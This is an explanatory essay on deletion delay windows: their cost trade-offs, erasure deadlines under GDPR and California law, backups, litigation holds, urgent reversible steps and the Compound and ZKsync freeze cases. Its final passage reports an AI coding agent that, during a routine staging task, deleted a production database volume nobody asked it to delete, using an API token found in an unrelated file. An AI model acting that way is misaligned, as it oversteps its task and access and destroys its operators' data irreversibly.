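A deleted resource may keep its name until it is purged. A customer who deletes a secret from AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and other secrets, can't use the console to create another with the same name for at least seven days, according to AWS's *How do I immediately delete a Secrets Manager secret*. Azure holds the names of deleted HSMs in the same way. This can block a program that repeatedly builds and removes a test system under fixed names, and it gives people a reason to bypass the waiting period. Adding a date or random suffix to each name usually avoids the problem.

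Google's storage service lets customers reuse a deleted bucket's name immediately. But if someone creates a new bucket with that name, the old one can't be restored until the customer removes the new one, which may interrupt something that is in use.

Quotas, which limit how many resources a customer may have, can be another reason to choose a shorter window. AWS mentions staying within its limit on encryption keys as one reason to delete them. If a service counts resources awaiting the purge towards the limit, a longer window uses up more of it. A team that deletes 50 test databases a day under a 30-day window would need room for 1,500 pending databases, so a limit of 1,000 would stop it from creating more.

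Holding data also leaves it exposed to theft. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals a set of deleted customer records, and the theft would cost $5 million. Each day of waiting then adds about $137 of expected loss, seven times the storage cost in the first example. Adding that amount to *c* shortens the best window from 20 days to nine.

Keeping deleted data adds much less risk of theft if the same records also exist in a live database, since a thief could take them from there anyway. A company can also reduce the risk by encrypting deleted data under a separate key, as Facebook does with its restoration logs, and by letting only a few people restore or read data awaiting the purge. These measures are often better than a shorter window because they leave more time to catch mistakes.

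### One window or several

The simplest policy is to give everything the same window. Staff and customers can remember it, so anyone who discovers a mistaken deletion knows the deadline. Nobody has to classify data, so valuable files can't lose their protection through a wrong label. An intruder also can't search for the category with the shortest wait.

The table compares a uniform 30-day window with the best window for three kinds of data. All the figures are invented. In each case, 1% of deletions are mistakes, which take five days to detect on average.

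| Data | Loss if purged by mistake | Holding cost per day | Best window | Cost at best window | Cost at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary query results | $100 | $1 | 0 days | $1 | $30 |
| Team documents | $20,000 | $1 | 18 days | $23 | $30 |
| Production database | $5 million | $20 | 31 days | $721 | $724 |

Using the same window for the documents and the database wastes little, even though one is worth 250 times as much as the other. Nearly all the waste comes from the temporary data. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of separate classes with one standard window and an exemption for data it can easily recreate. Resources that are expensive to keep idle, such as Azure's HSMs, may need their own class.

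Choosing the exemptions by cost alone is risky. Noer and Roth suggest turning off soft deletion for buckets where it would add more than a certain share, such as 20%, to the storage bill. With a seven-day window, a bucket reaches that 20% threshold when the customer deletes about 87% as much data each month as the bucket holds. Most such buckets probably contain temporary files, but one might contain customer orders that a program constantly rewrites.

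Noer and Roth also recommend asking how important the data are and whether another copy exists. An organisation should answer both questions before exempting a bucket. A bucket that nobody has classified should keep the standard window. Google Cloud lets an organisation use a tag to change the default for new buckets, so it could tag only the projects that handle temporary data.

### Minimum, default and maximum

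A service that lets customers choose a delay window has to set a minimum, a default and a maximum. The minimum limits the damage from a hasty or hostile request, so it should be long enough for the defenders' slowest likely response. The default applies to customers who haven't thought about the question, so it should suit data of unknown value. The maximum limits the cost of holding the data, and erasure laws may force it lower.

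AWS sets the default delay for deleting keys to its maximum of 30 days, while Google sets the default for stored files to its minimum of seven. Pricing may explain the difference, since AWS doesn't charge customers during the delay and Google charges full price. Azure's HSMs don't fit this pattern, because they have the longest default delay and Azure still charges the full hourly rate.

Google lists organisational policy, law, storage cost and a product's price and market position among the factors that determine a delay. Some of these have little to do with how quickly people notice mistakes, so a vendor's default may not come from a calculation like the one above.

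### Longer waits for bulk and unusual requests

The size of a request alone doesn't justify a longer wait. Deleting a thousand databases puts a thousand times as much at stake as deleting one, but holding them also costs a thousand times as much. The two effects cancel out in the formula, so the best window is still 20 days.

Large deletions warrant a longer wait for other reasons too. The data takes longer to restore, and the company may be unable to absorb the loss. Large requests may also be more likely to be wrong, because they often come from new or recently changed programs. If the chance of a mistake is 10% instead of 1%, the best window in the first example grows from 20 days to 31, and adding four days to restore the data brings it to 35.

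The same reasoning applies to small requests that look unusual, such as one from an account that has never deleted anything, or one to delete a database that a program used an hour ago. A system should add up each account's deletions over a day or a week. Otherwise an intruder can avoid the longer wait by splitting one large request into many small ones, and a faulty program may do the same by accident.

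If a system treats too many requests as unusual, the longer wait becomes normal and holds up more work. A company can test a rule for flagging unusual requests on last year's deletions before switching it on. If the rule would have delayed a third of them and caught no known mistakes, it needs changing.

### Extending the window after an objection

A fixed window delays every deletion by the same amount, whether or not anyone objects. In the first example, after 20 days without a complaint, the chance that a deletion is a mistake has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. If someone objects, and half of such objections prove correct, the expected loss from going ahead is $250,000, while holding the database for another 30 days costs $600.

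Extensions add little to the average cost because few deletions need them. If people object to 2% of deletions and each objection adds 30 days, the average cost is $12 per deletion, whereas adding 30 days to every window would cost $600 per deletion. A service with high holding costs can therefore keep its ordinary window fairly short, provided that someone is likely to notice a mistake before the window closes, since only an objection triggers an extension.

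Current services offer only partial substitutes. An AWS administrator can cancel a key's deletion, leave the key disabled during the investigation, and then schedule the deletion again. Azure doesn't let customers reschedule the deletion of an HSM, so they have to recover it and delete it again later. Both methods require someone to remember to request deletion again, and if nobody does, the customer keeps paying for a resource it meant to destroy.

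A built-in extension could avoid this by pausing the purge until a set date and naming the person who must decide. Without a date, one unanswered objection could keep data indefinitely. To renew the extension, the objector should have to give new information, such as the name of a program that still needs the database.

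## Erasure deadlines and duties to keep data

A company that holds personal data can't choose its window by cost alone, because people may have a legal right to have their data erased. The main erasure laws leave room for a short window after someone asks for removal if the company stops using the data immediately, but none of them gives a permitted number of days.

### One month to answer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Article 17 requires a controller to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, such as when it no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn consent. Article 12(3) gives the controller one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. The controller can take two more months if the number or complexity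 of requests makes that necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. Under Recital 59, an explanatory passage reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Rights of the data subject*, a controller must give reasons if it refuses a request.

An organization must reply to an erasure request even if it has already deleted the data on time. In July 2026 France's regulator, the CNIL, fined the engineering company EXTIA €300,000. According to the CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* (2026), EXTIA received 265 erasure requests in 2024, left 12 unprocessed, never told 166 people the outcome and told another 27 late. EXTIA argued that it had automatically deleted many job applicants' data anyway, but the CNIL answered that the company still had to tell them.

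The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to comply with an erasure request, as well as reply to it, within one month. Any pending-deletion window therefore has to close by then. In the ICO's *Right to erasure*, an organisation that receives a request on 3 September has until 3 October. A 30-day window that opened with that request would close on the last permitted day. After a request on 31 January, it would close too late, because the deadline is normally 28 February. The ICO suggests working to 28 days if a system needs a fixed number. Setting aside a week for the purge, a check that it worked and the reply leaves about three weeks for the window.

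The GDPR itself gives companies a reason to delay erasure. Article 5 requires controllers to protect data against accidental loss and destruction, and an intruder in someone's account can send an erasure request as easily as the owner can. Whether a delay is "undue" should therefore depend partly on what the company does with it. A two-week delay in which the owner is warned and can object has a clear purpose, and would be easier to defend than one that exists only because it was the software's default setting.

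Article 18 offers a model for handling the data in the meantime. It lets people demand that a controller restrict its use of their data, for instance while the data's accuracy is in dispute. The controller may still store the data, but may otherwise use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. Article 18 doesn't cover guarding against mistaken deletions, but a company can apply the same limits voluntarily. Soft deletion does roughly that if staff, advertising systems and analysts lose access along with the public.

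The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, has come close to endorsing this. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on investigations by 32 regulators into how organisations handle erasure, with responses from 764 organisations. The EDPB suggests restriction when a controller needs time to decide whether to grant a request. It suggests anonymising the data when the controller has decided to comply but needs time for the technical work. Anonymising would make a recovery window useless, because nobody can rebuild an account from properly anonymised records.

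One organisation in the review used a tool that, at the end of the retention period, moved a person's data to a separate system that employees couldn't access, then erased it a month later. The EDPB calls this an interesting solution and lists a similar arrangement among its best practices. But it also describes the separate system as anonymised, so it's unclear whether anyone could have restored the data. Bulgaria's regulator seems to prefer faster erasure. In the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), it highlights the automatic deletion of users' profiles "immediately without any delay" as a notable practice. There is a reasonable case for a short delay before erasure, but it rests more on the purpose of the rules than on any ruling.

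### 45 days in California

California gives companies longer to respond. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act require a business to confirm a deletion request within 10 business days and answer it within 45 calendar days, or 90 if it explains why it needs more time. The 45 days run from receipt and include any time spent verifying the requester's identity. A 30-day window leaves about two weeks before that deadline. In the UK, a company with real doubts about someone's identity need not comply until it has the information it asked for.

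Different deadlines apply to data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Since January 2026, California's Delete Act has let residents send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the data within 45 days of receiving them. A request made just after a broker collects the latest batch can therefore take about 90 days. The fine is $200 per request for each day of delay.

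A broker could fit a 30-day window into its 45-day deadline, but it has less need for one than a company holding the only copy of someone's photographs, because the broker got its data elsewhere and could often get them again. To address this, the Delete Act requires brokers to repeat the deletion at least every 45 days, so a broker has to keep enough information to recognise a person whose data it has erased.

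### Backups and "beyond use"

Most backups are hard to edit. A backup may be a compressed copy of an entire database, and deleting one record can mean restoring the whole copy, removing the record and making the backup again. Companies also want their backups to be hard to alter, because ransomware gangs try to destroy them.

The ICO lets a company erase the live data immediately and leave a copy in the backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, as long as the company puts that copy "beyond use" by not using it for any other purpose. The company must be "absolutely clear" with the person about what will happen to the copy.

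The idea predates the GDPR. The IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, reported the ICO's four conditions at the time. The organisation must not try to use the data in a way that could affect the person, must give no other organisation access, must protect the data, and must delete them permanently once it can. In 2012 data protection law stopped applying to data that met these conditions. The ICO now says more cautiously that keeping such data in a backup "may be unlikely" to pose a significant risk, depending on the circumstances.

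California's regulations are more definite, allowing a business to leave data in an archive or backup until it restores that backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose.

Within the EU, regulators disagree. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* (2025), from a Polish consultancy, compares several positions:

| Authority | Position on a valid erasure request |
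|---|---|
| Denmark | Delete from backups if technically feasible; otherwise keep a register and delete again after any restore |
| France | Delete from live systems, tell the person when the backups will expire, and make sure a restore doesn't bring the data back |
| Netherlands | Deleting one person's data is not always technically possible, for example on backup tapes |
| Poland | Delete from backups too, even if it takes a long time |

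Poland's data protection regulator, UODO, takes the strict view in *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) that a controller must erase the data from backups as well. Controllers should therefore choose backup systems that make this possible, according to UODO. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, however, had accepted in a guide for financial technology companies that data could stay in a secured backup until the whole copy expired.

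ODO 24 argues that the strict view leaves companies with an impossible choice, because good protection against ransomware relies on backups that nobody can change for a set period. Cryptographic erasure partly solves this if the company encrypts each person's data under a separate key, because it can destroy the key without changing the backup. The company must keep the keys out of its long-lived backups, or a restore could bring back a destroyed key and make the data readable again. It also needs a recovery window for the keys.

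Half the regulators that responded to the EDPB's review were concerned about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing data from backups on request and waited for old copies to expire. Others deleted in increments over long periods, and one regulator found it hard to tell whether this was "without undue delay". The EDPB accepts that altering a backup may not always be advisable. It says it may issue guidance on what the phrase means for backups, so companies still lack a common European deadline.

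### When a restored backup brings data back

Suppose a company erases an account on 10 June, its database fails on 20 June, and engineers restore a backup made on 1 June. The restore brings back the account, along with any advertising profile. The person has no reason to check, because the company sent a letter confirming the erasure.

A suppression list, which here means a record of every erasure the company must repeat after a restore, prevents this. Engineers load the backup into a system users can't reach, repeat every erasure made since the backup date, check that the data are gone, and only then reconnect the system. The EDPB says organisations should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible.

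If the list is stored only in the database it protects, restoring that database to 1 June also removes the entry for 10 June. Denmark's regulator uses an inspection questionnaire, *Spørgeskema i forbindelse med tilsynsbesøg*, to ask how an organisation stops erased data from returning after a restore and how it protects the integrity of the deletion logs it must rerun.

The list should contain as little as possible, since a register of names and email addresses would keep some of the data people asked the company to erase. According to ODO 24, the Danish regulator recommends identifying the record to delete without including personal data. An internal account number is often enough. The company can delete each entry once the last backup containing that person's data has expired.

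Sometimes the company restores a backup because a faulty program deleted the wrong accounts. If those deletions are on the list, running it will delete the accounts again. Each entry should identify the request behind it, so that engineers can skip the program's mistakes and repeat only genuine erasures. Accounts restored during their window shouldn't be on the list, which is a good reason to add entries at the purge rather than at the request.

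Erased data can also return without being restored from a backup. InfoQ's *Netflix Tackles Data Deletion at Scale with Centralized Platform Architecture* reports that Netflix engineers call this "data resurrection" and blame misconfiguration, machines that stay offline too long, and faulty synchronisation. Cassandra, one of the databases Netflix uses, keeps copies of each row on several machines. It records a deletion as a marker, which by default it can remove after ten days. A machine that was offline for that whole period still has the old row when it returns, and may copy it back to the others. Netflix runs regular audits to find data that should have been deleted, and tracks how long any data has been kept past its retention period.

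### From request to last backup

The following illustrative timeline is for a UK company with a 14-day window. Its backup schedule, taken from an example by ODO 24, keeps daily copies for 10 days and monthly copies for a year.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives an emailed request, hides the account and writes to every address it has on file |
| 3 | The person confirms their identity, and the 14-day window opens |
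| 17 | The window closes and the company purges the live data |
| 18 | The company checks the purge and tells the person when the last backup will expire |
| 27 | The last daily backup containing the data expires |
| Up to 382 | The last monthly backup containing the data expires |

Hiding the account on day 0 lets an impostor take someone's account offline for a few days with a false request. This is a small drawback, because the owner can reverse it and the messages sent on day 0 provide a warning. If the request came from the owner's signed-in account, the company might not need another identity check, but the window would still be useful in case an intruder had taken over the account.

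The company continues to copy hidden data into its backups until the purge. The last copy therefore disappears after the identity check, the window and the longest backup period added together:

3 + 14 + 365 = 382 days

Cutting the window from 14 days to seven would shorten this total by one week, while keeping monthly backups for only 90 days would shorten it by 275 days. A company worried about how long erased data remain should look at its backups first, although shorter backup periods also make it harder to repair errors that people notice late.

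Regulators are more relaxed about backups, but mistaken erasures would be much harder to undo if the company dropped the window and relied on backups instead, as Facebook found with its lost videos in 2018. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues explain that engineers can use ordinary backups to restore a whole database to an earlier moment but can't practically reverse one selected deletion.

Facebook's policy in 2020 was to complete deletions within 90 days, after which data could remain in backups for up to 90 more. That gives a normal maximum of 180 days, the same as Google Cloud's commitment. Most Facebook deletions were small and finished within a day. The 90 days allowed for large accounts and technical failures. A few deletions took longer, but the system had to keep making progress on them. The GDPR's one-month deadline plus its two-month extension also comes to roughly 90 days, but a company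 must justify the extension by the complexity or number of the requests, so it can't build the extra time into every deletion.

Google Cloud aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request, but it can take up to 180 days after the customer deletes the data to remove every copy. If a shop stores its buyers' records on Google Cloud and waits 30 days before deleting them, the last copy could remain for up to 210 days after a buyer asks for erasure. The shop, as the controller, has to explain that delay to the buyer.

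Netflix can recover deleted data for 30 days. According to InfoQ, its platform has deleted 76.8 billion rows from 1,300 datasets without losing anything by mistake. This shows that a 30-day recovery period can work at very large scale, but it is weaker evidence about personal data, because a major reason for building the platform was to remove data left over from software tests.

### Laws and lawsuits that stop the purge

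A company may also have a duty to keep data that someone wants erased. Article 17 makes exceptions for data that a controller needs to comply with EU or national law, or to bring or defend legal claims. Denmark's regulator questioned six online casinos in 2025, and three had refused more than half their erasure requests, though five of the six received no more than ten requests in 2024. The regulator considered the refusals justified overall, since laws including those against money laundering require casinos to keep customer data.

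These exceptions cover only the data that the duty requires an organisation to keep. A casino may have to keep records of a customer's payments but erase the record of which advertisements the customer clicked on. The EDPB found one organisation that applied its longest retention period to everything because it couldn't work out which period applied to which use. The EDPB recommends storing retained data separately or restricting its use.

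Lawsuits create a less predictable duty to keep data. In the United States, an organisation that reasonably expects to be in a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, which includes stopping automatic purges that would destroy it. Its lawyers issue a *litigation hold* telling staff not to delete that evidence. Courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve evidence, most severely if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

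The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to examine what ChatGPT had produced for users. OpenAI normally purged deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to keep and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those covered by users' deletion requests or privacy laws. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order.

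A chat that a user deleted in mid-April was still awaiting its purge when the preservation order arrived, so OpenAI had to keep it indefinitely instead of purging it after 30 days. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise customers and programmers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing any of their data. OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

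The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI returned to its 30-day practice, except for accounts the publishers had identified. The chats it had already preserved remained available for the case, so users who deleted chats in June had less privacy than those who did so in October.

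Keeping European users' data posed a further difficulty for OpenAI, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only EU and member state law, not orders from American courts. A company in this position would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, and would be safer preserving as little as the court allows.

A system needs a separate way to place a hold, because cancelling the deletion would put the chat back in the user's history. During a hold, the data should stay hidden, the purge should be suspended, and a named person should be responsible for reviewing the hold. After a four-month hold, most items are past their original purge date, so a simple program would destroy them all within minutes of the hold being lifted. Delaying the purge for a few days after each release would give the lawyers time to notice if someone had lifted the wrong hold, before the evidence is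 gone.

### Removal within an hour or two days

Some laws require action much sooner than the GDPR. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, a company that hosts users' material must remove it, or disable access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The authority normally explains the procedure at least 12 hours before it first sends a company an order, because one hour is too short to find out who should act.

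The same regulation requires the company to preserve the removed material for six months, in case of a complaint, a court review or a criminal investigation. If the order comes from another EU country, the authority in the company's home country can examine it within 72 hours. If that authority finds that the order seriously breached the regulation or fundamental rights, the company must restore the material. A company that destroyed the material to meet the one-hour deadline could not restore it, and would already have broken the duty to preserve it.

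The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made fakes. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act doesn't define "remove" as permanent destruction, and it protects platforms from lawsuits when they disable access in good faith as well as when they remove material. A platform can therefore probably comply by blocking the image everywhere and purging it later. It can keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, to find identical copies without keeping the image.

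A hidden copy lets a platform restore an image removed because of a false request, which matters because the Act doesn't require platforms to give the person who posted it a chance to object. But if the copy leaked, it would repeat the harm the victim reported. The platform should encrypt the copy, let very few people open it, and purge it after days, not months, unless another law requires keeping it. If the image shows a child and the platform reports it to the national clearinghouse for such cases, federal law requires the platform to preserve the reported material for a year.

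## Urgent requests that do not need immediate destruction, and those that do

Most urgent deletion requests don't require immediate destruction. The person asking wants to stop a leak, a growing bill or an outage, and a reversible step often does that as fast as deletion while leaving time to check whether the request was right. For example, a platform can usually obey a one-hour removal order by hiding the material.

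An ordinary deletion request is often enough for an urgent request, because soft deletion cuts off access immediately. In those cases, skipping the rest of the delay would make recovery impossible without stopping the harm any sooner.

### Reversible steps for seven urgent problems

The times in the table are rough estimates for a team that already has the permissions it needs.

| Problem | Effect needed | Reversible step | Likely time |
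|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credential | Nobody can sign in with it | Revoke it | Seconds to half an hour |
| Compromised encryption key | Intruders can't decrypt with it | Disable it, or restrict who can use it | Minutes |
| Runaway spending | The bill stops growing | Stop the servers or programs responsible | Minutes |
| Harmful file on public view | The public can't see it | Hide it and clear cached copies | Minutes to hours |
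| Full disk | Programs can write again | Expand the disk or move files elsewhere | Minutes to hours |
| Name needed for redeployment | The new system can start | Rename the new resource | Minutes |
| Sensitive data in the wrong place | The wrong people can't read the data | Isolate the copy by removing access | Minutes |

AWS gives programs access keys, which work like passwords. An administrator can deactivate a key and later use it again unchanged, according to AWS's *Delete access keys for the root user*. To delete a key belonging to the root user, the account's most powerful login, the administrator must first take this reversible step by choosing "Deactivate", and then type the key's ID.

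When AWS discovers that a customer's access key has become public, it automatically blocks some of the actions an intruder might take, such as creating new resources. It leaves other permissions in place to avoid disrupting the customer's work. Deactivating the key would be safer, but it would also stop any of the customer's programs that rely on it.

Deleting a credential may not stop it working immediately. Aikido Security (2026) found that Google API keys, which let programs use services such as Maps and Gemini, could work for up to 23 minutes after deletion. In each of ten trials, its researchers deleted a key, then sent several requests a second until the key stopped working. The median delay was about 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. SC Media reports a four-second delay for a similar problem at AWS. Google first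 declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report as an urgent bug on 22 May 2026.

An administrator should keep testing a revoked credential until the service rejects it. The intruder may also have other ways in by then, so AWS advises customers to look for any access the intruder still has and invalidate temporary credentials.

Disabling an encryption key stops its use without scheduling its destruction. If a company still needs the old key to decrypt its data and re-encrypt it under a new one, it can instead block everything except the program doing this work from using the old key. Destroying the old key first would make the data unreadable to the company too, and it wouldn't help if an intruder had already copied the key or the decrypted data.

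Some of the other steps also have drawbacks. Stopping a server usually ends the charge for running it but not for its disks, and some servers have temporary disks that lose their contents when the server stops. Expanding a full disk may commit the customer to a larger bill, because many cloud disks can't be shrunk. But deleting files instead may not free any space until the purge.

### When only destruction helps

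An intruder with an administrator's access may be able to restore or read soft-deleted data. Removing the intruder is better than purging the data because it protects everything else too, but it may take too long if the intruder has locked the defenders out. An immediate purge may then be the only way to stop the intruder from reading the data.

Before purging, the defenders should have logs showing that the intruder is still active and a test showing that the intruder's account can reach the deleted data. They should also confirm that another copy exists out of the intruder's reach, or that the owner would rather lose the data than risk its exposure. If the logs show that the intruder has already downloaded everything, a purge gains little. The evidence shouldn't come only from the person asking for the purge, because an intruder could invent an emergency to get data destroyed.

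A contract can also require a supplier to destroy a customer's files within, say, 24 hours of the end of a project and certify that it has done so. Hiding the files wouldn't satisfy that clause. The supplier should read the signed contract, confirm the order through a contact it already has on file, and check that no litigation hold covers the files. When it negotiates the next contract, it can ask for a deadline long enough to fit its normal delay.

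Another company may hold a copy of the data that the owner can't block access to. For example, a supplier that sends customer records to the wrong firm can ask that firm to destroy them. The supplier can use a transfer log to identify which file went where, and can check that it still has the original.

Sometimes only a purge stops the charges, as with Azure's deleted HSMs. To justify an immediate purge, the requester needs the price list and proof that the HSM holds no keys anyone needs. If purge protection is on, nobody can purge the HSM early, even with that evidence.

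A company can plan for these cases, so they belong on an expedited path. For each one, the company should decide what evidence to require, who checks it, and how much of the wait to keep. Deleting a misplaced copy, for instance, might need only an hour's wait once a program has confirmed that the copy is identical to the original. A request that doesn't fit any planned case should wait the full delay or go through the break-glass override.

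### Compound's seven-day wait

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, shows what can happen when a system has neither a faster route for urgent changes nor a freeze that covers the problem. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to its software. Compound requires two days of review, three of voting and two in a timelock, so every change takes at least seven days.

Compound's Proposal 62 took effect on 29 September 2021 after a vote of 729,781 to none. It let voters set separate COMP rewards for lenders and borrowers, but a bug allowed some users to claim far more than they had earned. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that evening that users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million.

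Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments. Compound's programs run automatically on the blockchain, and *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) explains that such programs can keep working without their developers' involvement. Compound's emergency pause covers only deposits, borrowing, transfers and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, not rewards.

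Leshner estimated that the loss would be at most 280,000 COMP, because that was all the payout program held. But the program also received a steady flow of COMP from a larger reserve, so more was at risk. Tally, which runs a website for blockchain voting, put the total at about 480,000 COMP.

Within hours of the bug's discovery, a member proposed temporarily turning off rewards. Voters approved the proposal by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October. The change would have caused transactions to fail on other services that collected COMP for their users. According to Tally, some opponents had argued that keeping those services running mattered more than saving the remaining COMP. A replacement that fixed the bug without breaking those services took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change.

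Meanwhile, Leshner asked users to return the COMP. Morris (2021) reported in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* that Leshner offered to let them keep 10% and warned that anything else they kept would be reported to the US tax authorities as income. Some users replied that the threat had put them off. Leshner withdrew it within two hours, calling it "bone-headed".

On 14 October, Compound (2021) counted 163,000 COMP returned, 130,000 never claimed and about 200,000 still missing. At roughly $300 each, the missing tokens were worth $60 million. About 59% of the exposed COMP was not lost, but only because users returned it or never claimed it.

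Users claimed about 363,000 COMP in total, around 195,000 of it after the first evening. A freeze on rewards that night could have kept roughly that much in the system, which is nearly as much as Compound eventually lost.

Leshner defended Compound's governance. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, he told Bloomberg that the bug didn't cast doubt on the safety of such services, but was "a wake-up call" for them to improve how they introduced changes.

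Leshner was right that the process for checking changes needed work, because a week's notice and a unanimous vote had failed to catch the bug. Compound later hired the security company OpenZeppelin to review proposals, according to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024). The wait also had the legitimate purpose of stopping anyone from rushing through malicious code. But better checking only makes bugs rarer and doesn't help people stop the next one sooner.

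Tally suggested an expedited path for urgent proposals, with a shorter delay but a higher share of votes needed for approval. This path would still have taken time, so Compound would also have needed a freeze to limit the loss while people voted.

Compound's delay also did little to stop a proposal that members did notice. In July 2024, voters approved a transfer of 499,000 COMP that many in the community considered an attack. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that nobody had the power to veto it. Compound has since added a way to cancel malicious proposals during the delay, and *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) describes quarterly drills for the people who operate it.

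### Why a freeze needs limits

ZKsync, a group of blockchains built on Ethereum, has a freeze for security emergencies. Under its *Schedule 3*, a soft freeze lasts 12 hours and a hard freeze lasts seven days. The soft freeze needs fewer approvals, so it can start sooner. Approvers have committed to respond within six hours, which leaves time during a soft freeze to decide whether the threat justifies a hard one.

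A freeze stops deposits, withdrawals and communication between the chains, so neither thieves nor owners can take money out. An owner who needs that money to repay a loan elsewhere could lose their collateral. An intruder who gained control of the freeze could also use it to hold the whole network to ransom.

ZKsync originally limited this harm with cooldowns, or required gaps between freezes. In the version that OpenZeppelin (2024) audited in April 2024, a soft freeze could be repeated after three days and a hard freeze after two weeks. Hard freezes alone could still have stopped the network for up to half the time, indefinitely.

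By June, the developers had removed the cooldowns. They meant to allow only one freeze between software upgrades, but the software didn't enforce this limit. OpenZeppelin found that a hijacked council could keep the network frozen by starting one freeze after another, and the developers fixed the flaw.

Under the current rules, once the council has used both freezes, it can't start another until an emergency upgrade has passed, which requires the agreement of two other bodies. Without that upgrade, the council can stop the network for at most seven and a half days. The council can end a freeze early, and ZKsync's *Schedule 2* lets anyone lift one that has expired.

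If the developers don't finish a difficult repair within the seven-day limit, they may have to reopen a network that still has the flaw, or pass a partial fix that allows another freeze. There is little experience to show how often this would happen. The ZKsync Security Council (2025) lists several emergencies in its first 14 months, but no freezes.

A freeze also does less harm if it blocks fewer operations. Compound's emergency pause can't stop users from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans, so they can still leave during a crisis. That works if the fault is in some other operation, but not if thieves are using withdrawals to steal the money.

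A company freezing its own systems should set similar limits, but an automatic end doesn't suit every case. It suits a freeze on a shared database, because users can get back to work even if the person who started the freeze has gone home. But a block on a leaked credential should last until someone has replaced the credential, because the intruder would regain access if the block expired sooner.

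### Five questions to ask

Someone handling an urgent request can work through these questions in order:

1. What has to stop, and by when?
2. Which reversible step would stop it in time?
3. What harm would that step cause, and when would it end?
4. What harm would continue for as long as the data exist, and what is the evidence?
5. What would be lost if the request turned out to be wrong?

Suppose an engineer discovers on Friday afternoon that a program has put a file of 40,000 customer records in the wrong storage bucket. An outside contractor can read everything in the bucket, and the contractor's software copies new files every night at midnight. The bucket has a seven-day deletion window, which the engineer asks to skip.

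The contractor's access to the file has to stop before midnight. The engineer can remove that access in a few minutes, then use a test account with the contractor's permissions to check that it worked. Blocking the whole bucket would interrupt the contractor's other work all weekend, so the engineer blocks only the one file until the purge.

The company then finds in the access log that the contractor's software had already copied the file on Thursday night. The company can't block access to that copy, so it asks the contractor to destroy it and confirm in writing. Purging the company's own file would not affect the contractor's copy.

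Before deleting its own file, the company compares it with the customer database. The file contains 300 corrected addresses that are missing from the database because the program that created the file failed before saving them there. An immediate purge would have destroyed the only copy the company controlled. The engineer adds the addresses to the database on Monday, then deletes the file with the normal seven-day window.

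## Operations that destroy the same data without waiting

A seven-day window on deleting a file gives its owner seven days only if nobody can destroy the file faster in some other way. An administrator might destroy the key that encrypts it, for instance, or close the account that pays for it. Suppose several equivalent operations cause the same loss, and the first becomes irreversible after *d*₁ days, the second after *d*₂, and so on. The real delay is the shortest of them:

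min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

A 30-day window on one command gives no protection against someone who can use another command to destroy the same data immediately. The real delay for a person or program is the shortest delay among the operations they have permission to use to destroy that data, so it may be 30 days for a support worker and zero for an administrator.

An intruder who knows the system will choose the fastest operation. People who make mistakes don't choose, so the window still catches the mistakes that happen to go through it. In the first cost example, a 20-day window cut the average cost of a deletion from $5,000 to $492. If one deletion in ten goes through an operation with no delay, the average becomes:

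0.1 × $5,000 + 0.9 × $492 = $943

Lengthening the window wouldn't help, because 20 days is still the best delay for the other nine. Putting the same delay on the tenth would save an average of about $450 per deletion.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, kept its production database on Railway. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the volume that held the database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in a post that ETC Maryland, a web-hosting company, has republished.

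The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an API token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The deletion took one request to Railway's programming interface and, by Crane's account, nine seconds.

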